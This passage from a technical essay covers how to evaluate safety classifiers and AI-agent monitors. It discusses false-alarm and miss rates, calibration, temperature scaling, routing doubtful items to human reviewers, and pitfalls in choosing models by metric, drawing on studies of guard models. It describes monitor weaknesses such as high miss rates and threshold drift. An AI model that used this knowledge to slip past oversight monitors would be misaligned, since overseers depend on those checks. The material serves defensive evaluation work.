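The choice of harmful items matters just as much. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In Karne's study, described earlier, it caught 15% of indirectly worded requests at the same nominal rate. When two classifiers are tested on different sets, the difference in their catch rates may therefore reflect the test sets more than the classifiers.

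Even a threshold set on enough items may exceed its target false-alarm rate in use. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 benign cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On the test data, the two main activation-based monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%, so the test cases probably differed in kind. When harmful items are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so an operator can detect such a shift by checking what share of recent traffic the monitor flags.

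The operator also has to decide whether to measure the false-alarm rate per check or per task. A monitor that checks each action of an AI agent has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with n checks triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Keeping false alarms to 1% of harmless ten-step tasks would require a rate of about 0.1% per check, and the operator would need nearly 3,000 benign checks to set that threshold with 95% confidence.

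## Calibration and the choice of items for human review

Setting thresholds by how harmful each type of error is requires probabilities that are roughly correct. Sending doubtful items to human reviewers requires that the classifier's least confident verdicts be the ones most often wrong. A classifier can meet one requirement without meeting the other, and accuracy doesn't measure either.

### Calibration error

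If a classifier gives an item a probability p of being harmful, its confidence in its verdict at a threshold of 0.5 is the larger of p and 1 − p. To measure calibration, an evaluator usually sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts:

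ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins.

| Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.11, and the classifier is overconfident in both bins.

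A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless, like the forecaster described earlier who always gave a 50% chance of rain. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, for example when a classifier is too confident about benign items and not confident enough about harmful ones.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfidence works on the log-odds of the score, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides z by a positive constant T and converts the result back into a probability:

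p_T = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, 0.90 becomes 0.68 and 0.01 becomes 0.18. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled items outside the test set. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this method was the simplest of those it compared and often the most effective. It also found that a network's calibration can get worse while its classification error falls.

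Dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. The division also keeps the items in the same order. Accuracy at 0.5 and AUROC therefore do not change, however much the division improves the probabilities.

Scaling can change verdicts at other thresholds. An operator who flags every item that scores at least 0.10 would pass the item that scores 0.01 before scaling, but flag it after scaling raises its score to 0.18.

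### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured error rates, calibration and the ordering of errors for 13 models on the same items. The items, about 1,400 in total, come from seven public benchmarks, with 198 to 200 from each. They include harmful chatbot replies, jailbreak prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, moral judgements, and toxic statements about groups. About half the items in each benchmark are harmful.

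Six of the models are general-purpose language models that anyone can download, four are dedicated guards, and three are reference models that Hu left out of the ranking. Hu also left Qwen2.5-32B unranked because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. The general models had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, and Hu calculated their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

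| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 0.864 | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.126 | 0.038 |
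| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reference) | 0.815 | 0.165 | 0.208 | 0.109 | not given |

Gemma and R1-Distill-Llama-8B differ by only 1.2 percentage points in accuracy, which could be due to chance in a sample of 1,400 items. But on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, Gemma would miss 75 harmful items and raise 272 false alarms, while R1-Distill would miss 208 and raise 165. The other two reference models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, were about 85% accurate and missed 25% and 19% of harmful items, respectively.

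Gemma's low miss rate depends partly on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma's miss rate on the moral judgements rose from 6% to 46%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%. The same swap lowered OLMo's miss rate on those items from 80% to 2%. Rewording the instructions had less effect, changing which kind of error was more common in only one of 12 tests. An operator should therefore measure a model's error rates with the exact prompt it will use.

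All six general models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. They reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

Selecting a model by calibration alone would have been a serious mistake, because OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful items. It also had the lowest log loss, 0.730 compared with 1.506 for Gemma. OLMo's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones, and pooling the two partly hid the problem. Its lead in ECE disappeared after scaling, when Gemma averaged 0.037 and OLMo 0.048, so comparing unscaled models mostly measures miscalibration that a single constant can correct.

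Hu compared the guards with the general models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgements because guards aren't designed for them.

| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| Average of the general models | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 |

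The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. The results for WildGuard and Aegis may be too favourable because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

### How prevalence changes the choice

To compare the models at different prevalences, Hu used the earlier cost formula with the cost of a false alarm set to 1:

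R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is again the prevalence and λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The table applies it to four of the models and to two policies that need no model.

| Policy | π = 50%, λ = 1 | π = 5%, λ = 1 | π = 5%, λ = 10 | π = 50%, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.174 | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.511 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.261 | 1.123 |
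| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.220 | 0.528 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.320 | 0.120 | 0.364 | 2.754 |
| Flag nothing | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 5.000 |
| Flag everything | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.500 |

Gemma costs less than R1-Distill when half the items are harmful, but more when only 5% are. Hu concludes that Qwen2.5-32B is the best choice in most conditions, OLMo when harmful content is rare, and Gemma only when it is both common and costly to miss.

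The recommendation to use OLMo doesn't hold if the operator can also choose to flag nothing. When 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, flagging nothing produces fewer than half as many errors as OLMo. At these error rates, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo at every combination of π and λ where OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B, although the margin is narrow. The comparison also keeps each model's verdicts fixed, whereas an operator with calibrated scores could correct the scores for the lower prevalence and choose a better threshold.

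### Selective risk

An operator can send the classifier's least confident verdicts to human reviewers. Researchers call this selective classification or a reject option, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Coverage is the share of items the classifier still decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those items.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to balance selective risk and coverage. An operator can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for the first. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method kept almost 60% of the test images and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be among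 the network's top five guesses for 98% of the images it kept. A moderation team with a fixed number of reviewers faces the second problem, minimising risk at a fixed coverage.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. In the ten-item example, sending reviewers the two items each monitor is least confident about lowers monitor B's selective risk from 20% to 0% but raises monitor A's from 20% to 25%, because both of A's errors are among the eight items that remain.

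The next table shows the selective risk of the six general models in Safety-Flag. The last column follows from the figures for 100% and 50% coverage.

| Model | 100% coverage | 80% coverage | 50% coverage | Error rate in the half sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.326 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 0.390 |
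| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 0.397 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.228 |

Gemma makes fewer errors than Qwen2.5-7B when the models decide every item, but their error rates are equal when people review the half that each model is less confident about. OLMo is often wrong with high confidence. Even after its less confident half is sent to people, its error rate on the rest is higher than Gemma's on all items.

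Hu also asked the six models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Gemma's ECE, for instance, fell from 0.168 to 0.105, but the area under its risk-coverage curve rose from 0.082 to 0.097 (lower is better for both).

When the threshold is 0.5 and both errors count equally, temperature scaling keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't change any selective risk in the table. Suppose instead that a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 10, and that reviewers first take the item with the highest expected loss. An item scored 0.01 passes, with an expected loss of 0.10, and an item scored 0.40 is flagged, with an expected loss of 0.60, so reviewers would take the second item first. After scaling with T = 3, the scores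 are 0.18 and 0.47, both items are flagged, and the expected losses are 0.82 and 0.53, so reviewers would take the first item first. An operator who weights the errors unequally therefore needs calibrated scores to choose items for review.

### Which corrections help guard models

Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same seven benchmarks, which is easier than correcting a guard for unfamiliar traffic. Liu, Huang and colleagues had earlier tested nine guards on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), and got much smaller improvements from a temperature fitted on other data.

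Most of the guards were overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the replies. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, though these sets contained only 62 and 33 replies.

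Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining. For temperature scaling, they fitted T on XSTest and used it for all the datasets. Contextual calibration measures the guard's bias toward one verdict on a blank input and corrects for it. The first Llama Guard, for example, gives a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe. Batch calibration estimates the same kind of bias from a batch of unlabelled items. For a two-way verdict, these last two methods shift the log-odds by a constant, whereas temperature scaling divides them by T. The shift keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same, but it can change verdicts and therefore accuracy.

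Contextual calibration worked best on prompts, where it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the six guards tested. But it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, and it worsened the calibration of seven of the nine guards on replies. Temperature scaling improved calibration on replies for eight of the nine, usually by less than four percentage points, and worsened it for MD-Judge. Batch calibration was less reliable than contextual calibration on prompts. No method worked for every guard and dataset.

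Fitting the temperature on a small set of relevant labels clearly improved calibration. On prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, the XSTest temperature reduced the first Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data reduced it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3 on replies, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

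### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

If a classifier's own confidence doesn't identify its errors, a second model may be able to. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the content moderation firm Zefr, trained a simple linear model to estimate the probability that a language model's moderation verdict was correct. The predictor used the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether the language model had answered that the evidence was insufficient or the policy unclear. Those two answers could help a company decide when to send an item to a senior reviewer or revise its rules.

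On a set of 1,680 texts released by OpenAI, the predictor distinguished gpt-4o-mini's right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best measure of raw confidence. The number of items sent to reviewers fell from 331 to 148. The reported cost was $38 with the predictor, $127 with no review and $132 with the best measure of raw confidence, so reviewing by raw confidence cost more than it saved.

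The $38 is too low because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Let m be the cost of an error that nobody catches and v the cost of a review. Catching an error should change its cost from m to v, but the formula changes it from m to v − m. In the paper, v is about 0.64m. Counting each saving once gives a cost of about $123 for the predictor and about $219 for raw confidence. The predictor is still much better than raw confidence, but it is hardly better than no review. At these prices, even a perfect review pays for itself only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

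The predictor also did worse on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.752 for raw confidence.

Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied the same problem in *CorrectGuard* for services whose privacy rules prevent people from reading users' inputs. They tested predictors for three guardrails on 13 datasets, holding out one dataset at a time to test each predictor on verdicts for a type of data absent from its training.

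One predictor, GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, correctly judged 84% of the verdicts of Granite Guardian, which was right on only 58% of items. But judging whether a yes-or-no verdict is correct amounts to classifying the item again, since reversing every verdict judged wrong would produce a guardrail with 84% accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a stronger model than Granite Guardian, which has only about two billion parameters.

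Smaller models that the team trained for the task produced usable rankings but poor probabilities, with an ECE of at least 0.206. For each guardrail, the best ranking reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. To keep selective risk at or below 10%, however, the operator could accept only 24% to 36% of verdicts automatically. The researchers found the cut-offs for acceptance using the test labels, which an operator who cannot inspect the traffic would not have. They suggest sending the remaining items to a stronger automated evaluator when privacy rules allow it.

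### When reviewers make mistakes or run out of time

Selective risk leaves out the errors that reviewers make, and Bachar and colleagues' cost formula assumes they make none. If reviewers are wrong on a share r of the items they receive, the overall error rate is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × r.

| Model and share reviewed | r = 0 | r = 10% | r = 20% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
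| Gemma, no review | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, least confident 20% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma, least confident 50% | 4.2% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| OLMo, least confident 50% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 22.4% | 27.4% |

If reviewers make no mistakes, Gemma's overall error rate falls by more than half when they review 50% of items instead of 20%. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, the extra reviews don't lower the error rate. If they are wrong 30% of the time, reviewing half the items leads to more errors than reviewing none. With reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, OLMo needs half its items reviewed to match Gemma's error rate without any review.

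Reviewers may well make more mistakes on these items than on average, since content that is hard for a model to classify can also be ambiguous to a person. Some apparent errors may be disagreements about the policy. Hu had two stronger language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, both scored 1.00 against the original labels on XSTest but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, although they agreed closely with each other there. If e is the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong, a review is worth paying for only when (e − r) × m is greater than v. The operator therefore needs to estimate how often reviewers err on doubtful items, for example by giving some of them to several reviewers and having an expert settle disagreements.

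Time is an even tighter limit for a large service. At the reviewing speed assumed earlier, reading half of a million daily requests would take about 2,080 people. Five reviewers could read 1,200, or 0.12% of the total. Even if the classifier had got every one of those items wrong and the reviewers corrected them all, the overall error rate would fall by only 0.12 percentage points. Selective risk at 50% coverage is of little use to such a service, which needs to know how many serious errors are among the few items its reviewers can read.

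In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues proposed versions of accuracy and AUROC that evaluate the model and moderators as one system, with a limit on how many items the moderators can review. They found that sending moderators the items the model was least certain about consistently worked better than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

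The order in which reviewers work through the queue also matters. Suppose an operator sends half of Gemma's items to reviewers, who make no mistakes but have time for only 20% of all items, and the automatic verdict stands for every unreviewed item. The overall error rate is 12.1% if the reviewers pick items from the queue at random, and 10.1% if they start with the least confident verdicts.

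## Experiments on which candidate each metric selects

Disagreement between metrics doesn't by itself show that changing metrics would give an operator a better classifier, so researchers have to select candidates by each metric and test the selected ones on new items. The results are mixed. In one experiment, choosing checkpoints by accuracy gave much worse probabilities than choosing them by log loss. In another, choosing a prompt by log loss produced a safety classifier that was wrong more often than right.

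### Choosing a training checkpoint

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that predict whether an image model has classified an image correctly. Each probe is a small neural network. One version takes only the image model's confidence as input, and the other also takes routing signals, which describe the path an image took through the model. If the second version has a lower loss, researchers often conclude that routing signals contain information about errors that is missing from the confidence.

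To test this inference, Liang and colleagues replaced the real labels, "correct" and "incorrect", with random ones whose probabilities depended only on the confidence. This made the routing signals useless, so any apparent benefit from them would be a false finding. They counted a false finding whenever adding the signals improved both log loss and Brier score on held-out items, with the 95% confidence interval for each improvement above zero.

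The team trained the probes in scikit-learn by minimising log loss, but the library's early-stopping option keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a validation split. To isolate the effect of this rule, the team trained each probe for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and took two checkpoints from the same run. In the table, excess loss is the probe's log loss minus the log loss of the probabilities that generated the labels.

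| Checkpoint chosen by | Excess loss, confidence only | Excess loss, with routing | Apparent gain from routing | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.0264 | 0.0144 | +0.0119 | 50 of 120 |
| Validation log loss | 0.0007 | 0.0080 | −0.0073 | 0 of 120 |

The accuracy rule produced false findings because it selected checkpoints from different stages of training for the two versions of the probe. Each validation split held only about 400 items, and accuracy doesn't change when probabilities improve without crossing 0.5. For the version with confidence only, the accuracy rule picked epoch 18 on average, while log loss would have picked epoch 56. For the version with routing signals, the averages were 37 and 42. The confidence-only version was therefore much further from fully trained, and the resulting difference was mistaken for a benefit of the routing signals.

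A separate implementation in another software library gave 83 false findings out of 120 with the accuracy rule and none with log loss. When the team replaced the routing signals with random numbers, the accuracy rule gave 80 false findings and log loss again gave none. They then ran all 1,920 evaluations in their benchmark, some of which gave the probes more of the image model's output, and used log loss to choose both when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. This eliminated all 528 false findings.

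Developers make the same kind of comparison when they test whether a model's activations add anything to a text monitor, so this error could easily occur in safety work. The experiment covered only image classification, and two of the six models accounted for 39 of the 50 false findings. It also scored the checkpoints by log loss and the Brier score, so it doesn't show that choosing by log loss reduces the number of wrong verdicts.

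The comparison was also poor at detecting real information when it used the log-loss rule. When Liang and colleagues added a weak signal, worth about 0.005 in log loss, the comparison missed it in all 40 trials. A different test, which compared the real routing signals with reshuffled ones that kept their estimated relationship to the outputs, detected it in 21. The accuracy rule reported a gain in 16 of 20 trials in one setting with the signal, but also in 11 of 20 trials without it.

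### Choosing by ranking to reduce errors

If an operator only wants fewer errors, choosing by accuracy seems obviously right. *Proper Model Selection with Significance Test* (2008) compares this intuition to the idea that a student who wants a high score on one exam should practise for that exam rather than a different one.

Rosset (2004), in *Model Selection via the AUC*, found that AUROC can be a better guide than the error rate itself for choosing the model that will make the fewest errors in future. He explained this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Using AUROC introduces approximation error, because it measures something slightly different from what the operator wants. But AUROC uses the order of all the items, so it can vary less from sample to sample, which reduces estimation error. On a small test set, this reduction can outweigh the approximation error.

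In the ten-item example, monitors A and B tie on accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but A becomes less accurate than B if every score shifts up or down by 0.10. A's lower AUROC was a sign that its accuracy depended on the exact threshold.

Cortes and Mohri point out that algorithms designed to minimise the error rate may not achieve the best AUROC, so an operator who needs a good ranking has even less reason to select by accuracy.

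### Breaking ties between scores

Coarse scores can also hide a difference between two replies when a language model judges them. A judge that rates replies from 1 to 9 normally outputs its most probable number and discards the other probabilities. Suppose it gives one reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both replies get a 7, but their probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

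*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two ways of reading a judge on pairs of replies where people had already marked the better one. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half. Using the judge's average score was more accurate than the other method in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The table gives results for two judges that rated each reply separately, without first writing out their reasoning.

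| Judge | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, average score | Share of pairs tied on most probable score | Accuracy of average score on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Almost all of the improvement came from ties. For GPT-4o, ties made up 17% of the pairs, and raising accuracy on them from 50% to 72% added 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. These tie-breaks were much more accurate than a coin toss, unlike the alphabetical tie-break described earlier.

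A finer scale didn't reduce ties. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 99, its most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the benefit of averaging, because they then put nearly all the probability on one number. On the safety questions, Llama's accuracy after reasoning was 76.2% with the most probable score and 73.0% with the average. The extra detail in a score can mislead, so evaluators have to check it against human labels.

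### A prompt that was wrong more often than right

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) found a case where choosing by log loss gave a very poor result. They prompted seven vision-language models to label images "unsafe" or "safe", and used the probability of "unsafe" as the score. For each model, they tried 15 wordings of the same instruction on 8,109 labelled images, of which 40.3% were unsafe.

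Prompt C3, which asked for the label first and allowed a short explanation in brackets, had the lowest log loss for two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table compares C3 with the median of the 15 prompts on each measure.

| | Qwen, C3 | Qwen, median | Gemma, C3 | Gemma, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.265 | 1.716 | 1.758 | 2.691 |
| Wrong verdicts | 58.7% | 30.8% | 51.5% | 28.8% |
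| AUROC | 0.432 | 0.757 | 0.366 | 0.772 |
| Errors made with over 90% confidence | 28.9% | 70.6% | 57.1% | 92.8% |

With C3, both models ranked a random unsafe image below a random safe one more often than above it. C3 still scored better on log loss because the models' wrong predictions were less confident.

C3 had a lower log loss than B1, Qwen's second-best prompt by that metric, because its errors were penalized less, even though there were more of them. With B1, Qwen misclassified 27.7% of images, and the average penalty per error was 4.81, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 0.8%. With C3, it misclassified 58.7%, but the average penalty was 1.95, equivalent to a probability of about 14%. Errors therefore contributed 0.277 × 4.81 = 1.33 to B1's log loss and 0.587 × 1.95 = 1.14 to C3's. Correct verdicts added only 0.04 for B1 and 0.12 for C3.

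This can happen even though log loss is strictly proper, because both prompts gave scores far from the true probabilities. A forecast of 50% for every image has a log loss of 0.693, which is better than any of the 15 prompts with either model. Letting every image pass would have misclassified 40.3% of them, far fewer than C3 did. A developer could have seen from either comparison that log loss was mainly measuring overconfidence here. Across the 15 prompts, log loss was strongly correlated with the share of errors made confidently (0.92 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma) and hardly correlated with AUROC.

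Selecting by accuracy would have avoided the mistake, since the prompt with the fewest errors was B1 for Qwen, at 27.7%, and B2 for Gemma, at 26.6%. The result is limited to two of the seven models and one prompt, and Weng and colleagues don't claim it would recur with other models or prompts.

### Calibrating before comparing

The researchers avoided C3 by calibrating every candidate before comparing log losses. They combined each of the 15 prompts with four treatments: no correction, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling both rescales and shifts the log-odds, while isotonic regression replaces scores with observed frequencies without reversing their order. The researchers fitted each correction on four-fifths of the labelled images and measured the result on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had used every image for measurement. They then chose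 the combination with the lowest log loss.

| Selection rule | Qwen: prompt (errors, AUROC) | Gemma: prompt (errors, AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of raw scores | C3 (58.7%, 0.432) | C3 (51.5%, 0.366) |
| Accuracy | B1 (27.7%, 0.779) | B2 (26.6%, 0.777) |
| AUROC | B1, tied with C1 (27.7%, 0.779) | C2 (27.3%, 0.785) |
| Log loss after calibration | B1 (27.7%, 0.779) | C2 (27.3%, 0.785) |

The error rates and AUROCs are for the raw scores. On separate test images, log loss was 0.526 for Qwen's calibrated prompt, compared with 1.267 for the uncalibrated C3, and 0.521 for Gemma's, compared with 1.765.

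Calibrating a prompt after choosing it is not an adequate substitute for choosing the prompt and correction together. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores, so C3 would still rank images worse than chance. Reversing that order would raise its AUROC to only 0.57 for Qwen and 0.63 for Gemma. Across all seven models and two benchmarks, choosing the prompt and correction together improved log loss by an average of 0.070 over an uncalibrated average of the 15 prompts. Choosing the prompt first and then applying Platt scaling improved it by only 0.012.

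The advantage didn't carry over reliably to a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with questions. There, Gemma's calibrated prompt had a log loss of 0.758, worse than the 0.685 from giving every item a 40.3% chance of being unsafe. Weng and colleagues also tried calibrating the average of all 15 prompts, which requires 15 queries per item. The calibrated average had a higher log loss than the single calibrated prompt for all seven models on the first benchmark, but a lower one for six of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench.

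The most direct approach for an operator with a fixed false-alarm limit is to choose the prompt that catches the most at that limit. The next table gives averages for the seven models using uncalibrated scores, with prompts and thresholds chosen on training images to keep false alarms to 5%.

| Method | Catch rate, same benchmark | False-alarm rate, same benchmark | Catch rate, HoliSafe-Bench | False-alarm rate, HoliSafe-Bench |
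|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with lowest log loss | 17.2% | 5.4% | 28.9% | 17.4% |
| Prompt with highest catch rate at the limit | 30.7% | 5.9% | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Average of 15 prompts | 29.7% | 6.0% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma, which caught only about 3% of unsafe images with C3. But choosing directly for the target also raised the average catch rate of the other five models, from 22.7% to 29.2%. Every method far exceeded the false-alarm limit on HoliSafe-Bench. Even with calibration, the false-alarm rate was 19.5% for the single prompts and 17.4% for the average.

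### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers have already tried to create a metric for improvements that existing metrics miss. They noticed that adding a useful measurement, such as a blood test, to a risk model often raised AUROC very little. In 2008, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues proposed net reclassification improvement (NRI) in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*. They first counted only moves between risk categories, such as from low to medium. A later version counts any change in the score. In safety terms,

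NRI = (share of harmful items that move up − share that move down) + (share of benign items that move down − share that move up).

It ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive value is supposed to mean that the new model is better.

The formula rewards overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 items a score of 0.8 and another 100 a score of 0.2. Eighty items in the first group and 20 in the second are harmful. A developer then changes every 0.8 to 0.99 and every 0.2 to 0.01, without adding any information.

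| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.929 |

Of the 100 harmful items, 80 move up and 20 move down, which contributes 0.6 to the NRI. The benign items contribute another 0.6, for a total of 1.2. By this measure the change is a large improvement, although the items stay in the same order and the probabilities are worse.

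Hilden and Gerds (2014) demonstrated the problem in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*. In their simulations, even the best possible model, the one that had generated the data, could appear to improve without any new information. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that using separate test data doesn't solve it. When they added a useless predictor to a risk model and fitted the model on a limited sample, the NRI on new data was likely to be positive. Both papers recommend measures that poor calibration cannot inflate in this way, including the Brier score.

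NRI breaks many ties in accuracy, so it would do well on discriminancy. But a new metric also has to show no improvement, on average, when a change adds nothing. An evaluator can check this by adding random numbers to a classifier's inputs and repeating the comparison, as Liang and colleagues did.

### Differences that chance could explain

A test set is a sample, so a classifier's score on it varies by chance. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, the standard error on 1,000 items is

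√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points.

If a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% is tested on random samples of 1,000 items, its measured accuracy will fall between about 88.1% and 91.9% in 95% of samples. If two such classifiers are tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.34 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one is better.

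A paired comparison tests both classifiers on the same items, so only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the new version corrects 15 of the old version's errors and makes 5 new ones. Its accuracy is one point higher, and the standard error of that difference is now only about 0.45 points.

McNemar's test uses only these changed verdicts. If neither version were better, each changed verdict would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would have a probability of about 4%. If the new version had corrected 45 errors and made 35 new ones, its accuracy would still be one point higher, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 31%.

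McNemar's test can't detect a hidden improvement because it counts only changed verdicts. Monitors A and B in the ten-item example give the same verdicts, so there are no changes to count. When a new version fixes two misses but adds two false alarms, the changes cancel out and the test finds no difference, even if misses are far more harmful.

The same pairing works for other measures. For squared error, log loss or cost, the evaluator calculates the difference for each item, then the average difference and its standard error. For A and B, the average difference in squared error is 0.127 in B's favour, with a standard error of 0.046. AUROC and the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate are not averages over single items, so the evaluator can use the bootstrap instead, by drawing many random samples of the test items with replacement and recalculating the difference between the classifiers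 each time.

These intervals only describe the two fitted classifiers. In the routing experiment, they correctly showed that one probe had a lower loss than the other, but the difference was caused by a badly chosen checkpoint. A developer comparing training methods rather than finished models should therefore train several models with each method, using different random starting points.

### The best of many candidates

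Trying more candidates raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 90% and the developer tests them on 1,000 items. The second column shows the results if their errors are unrelated. The third uses a correlation of 0.75 between errors, because checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same items.
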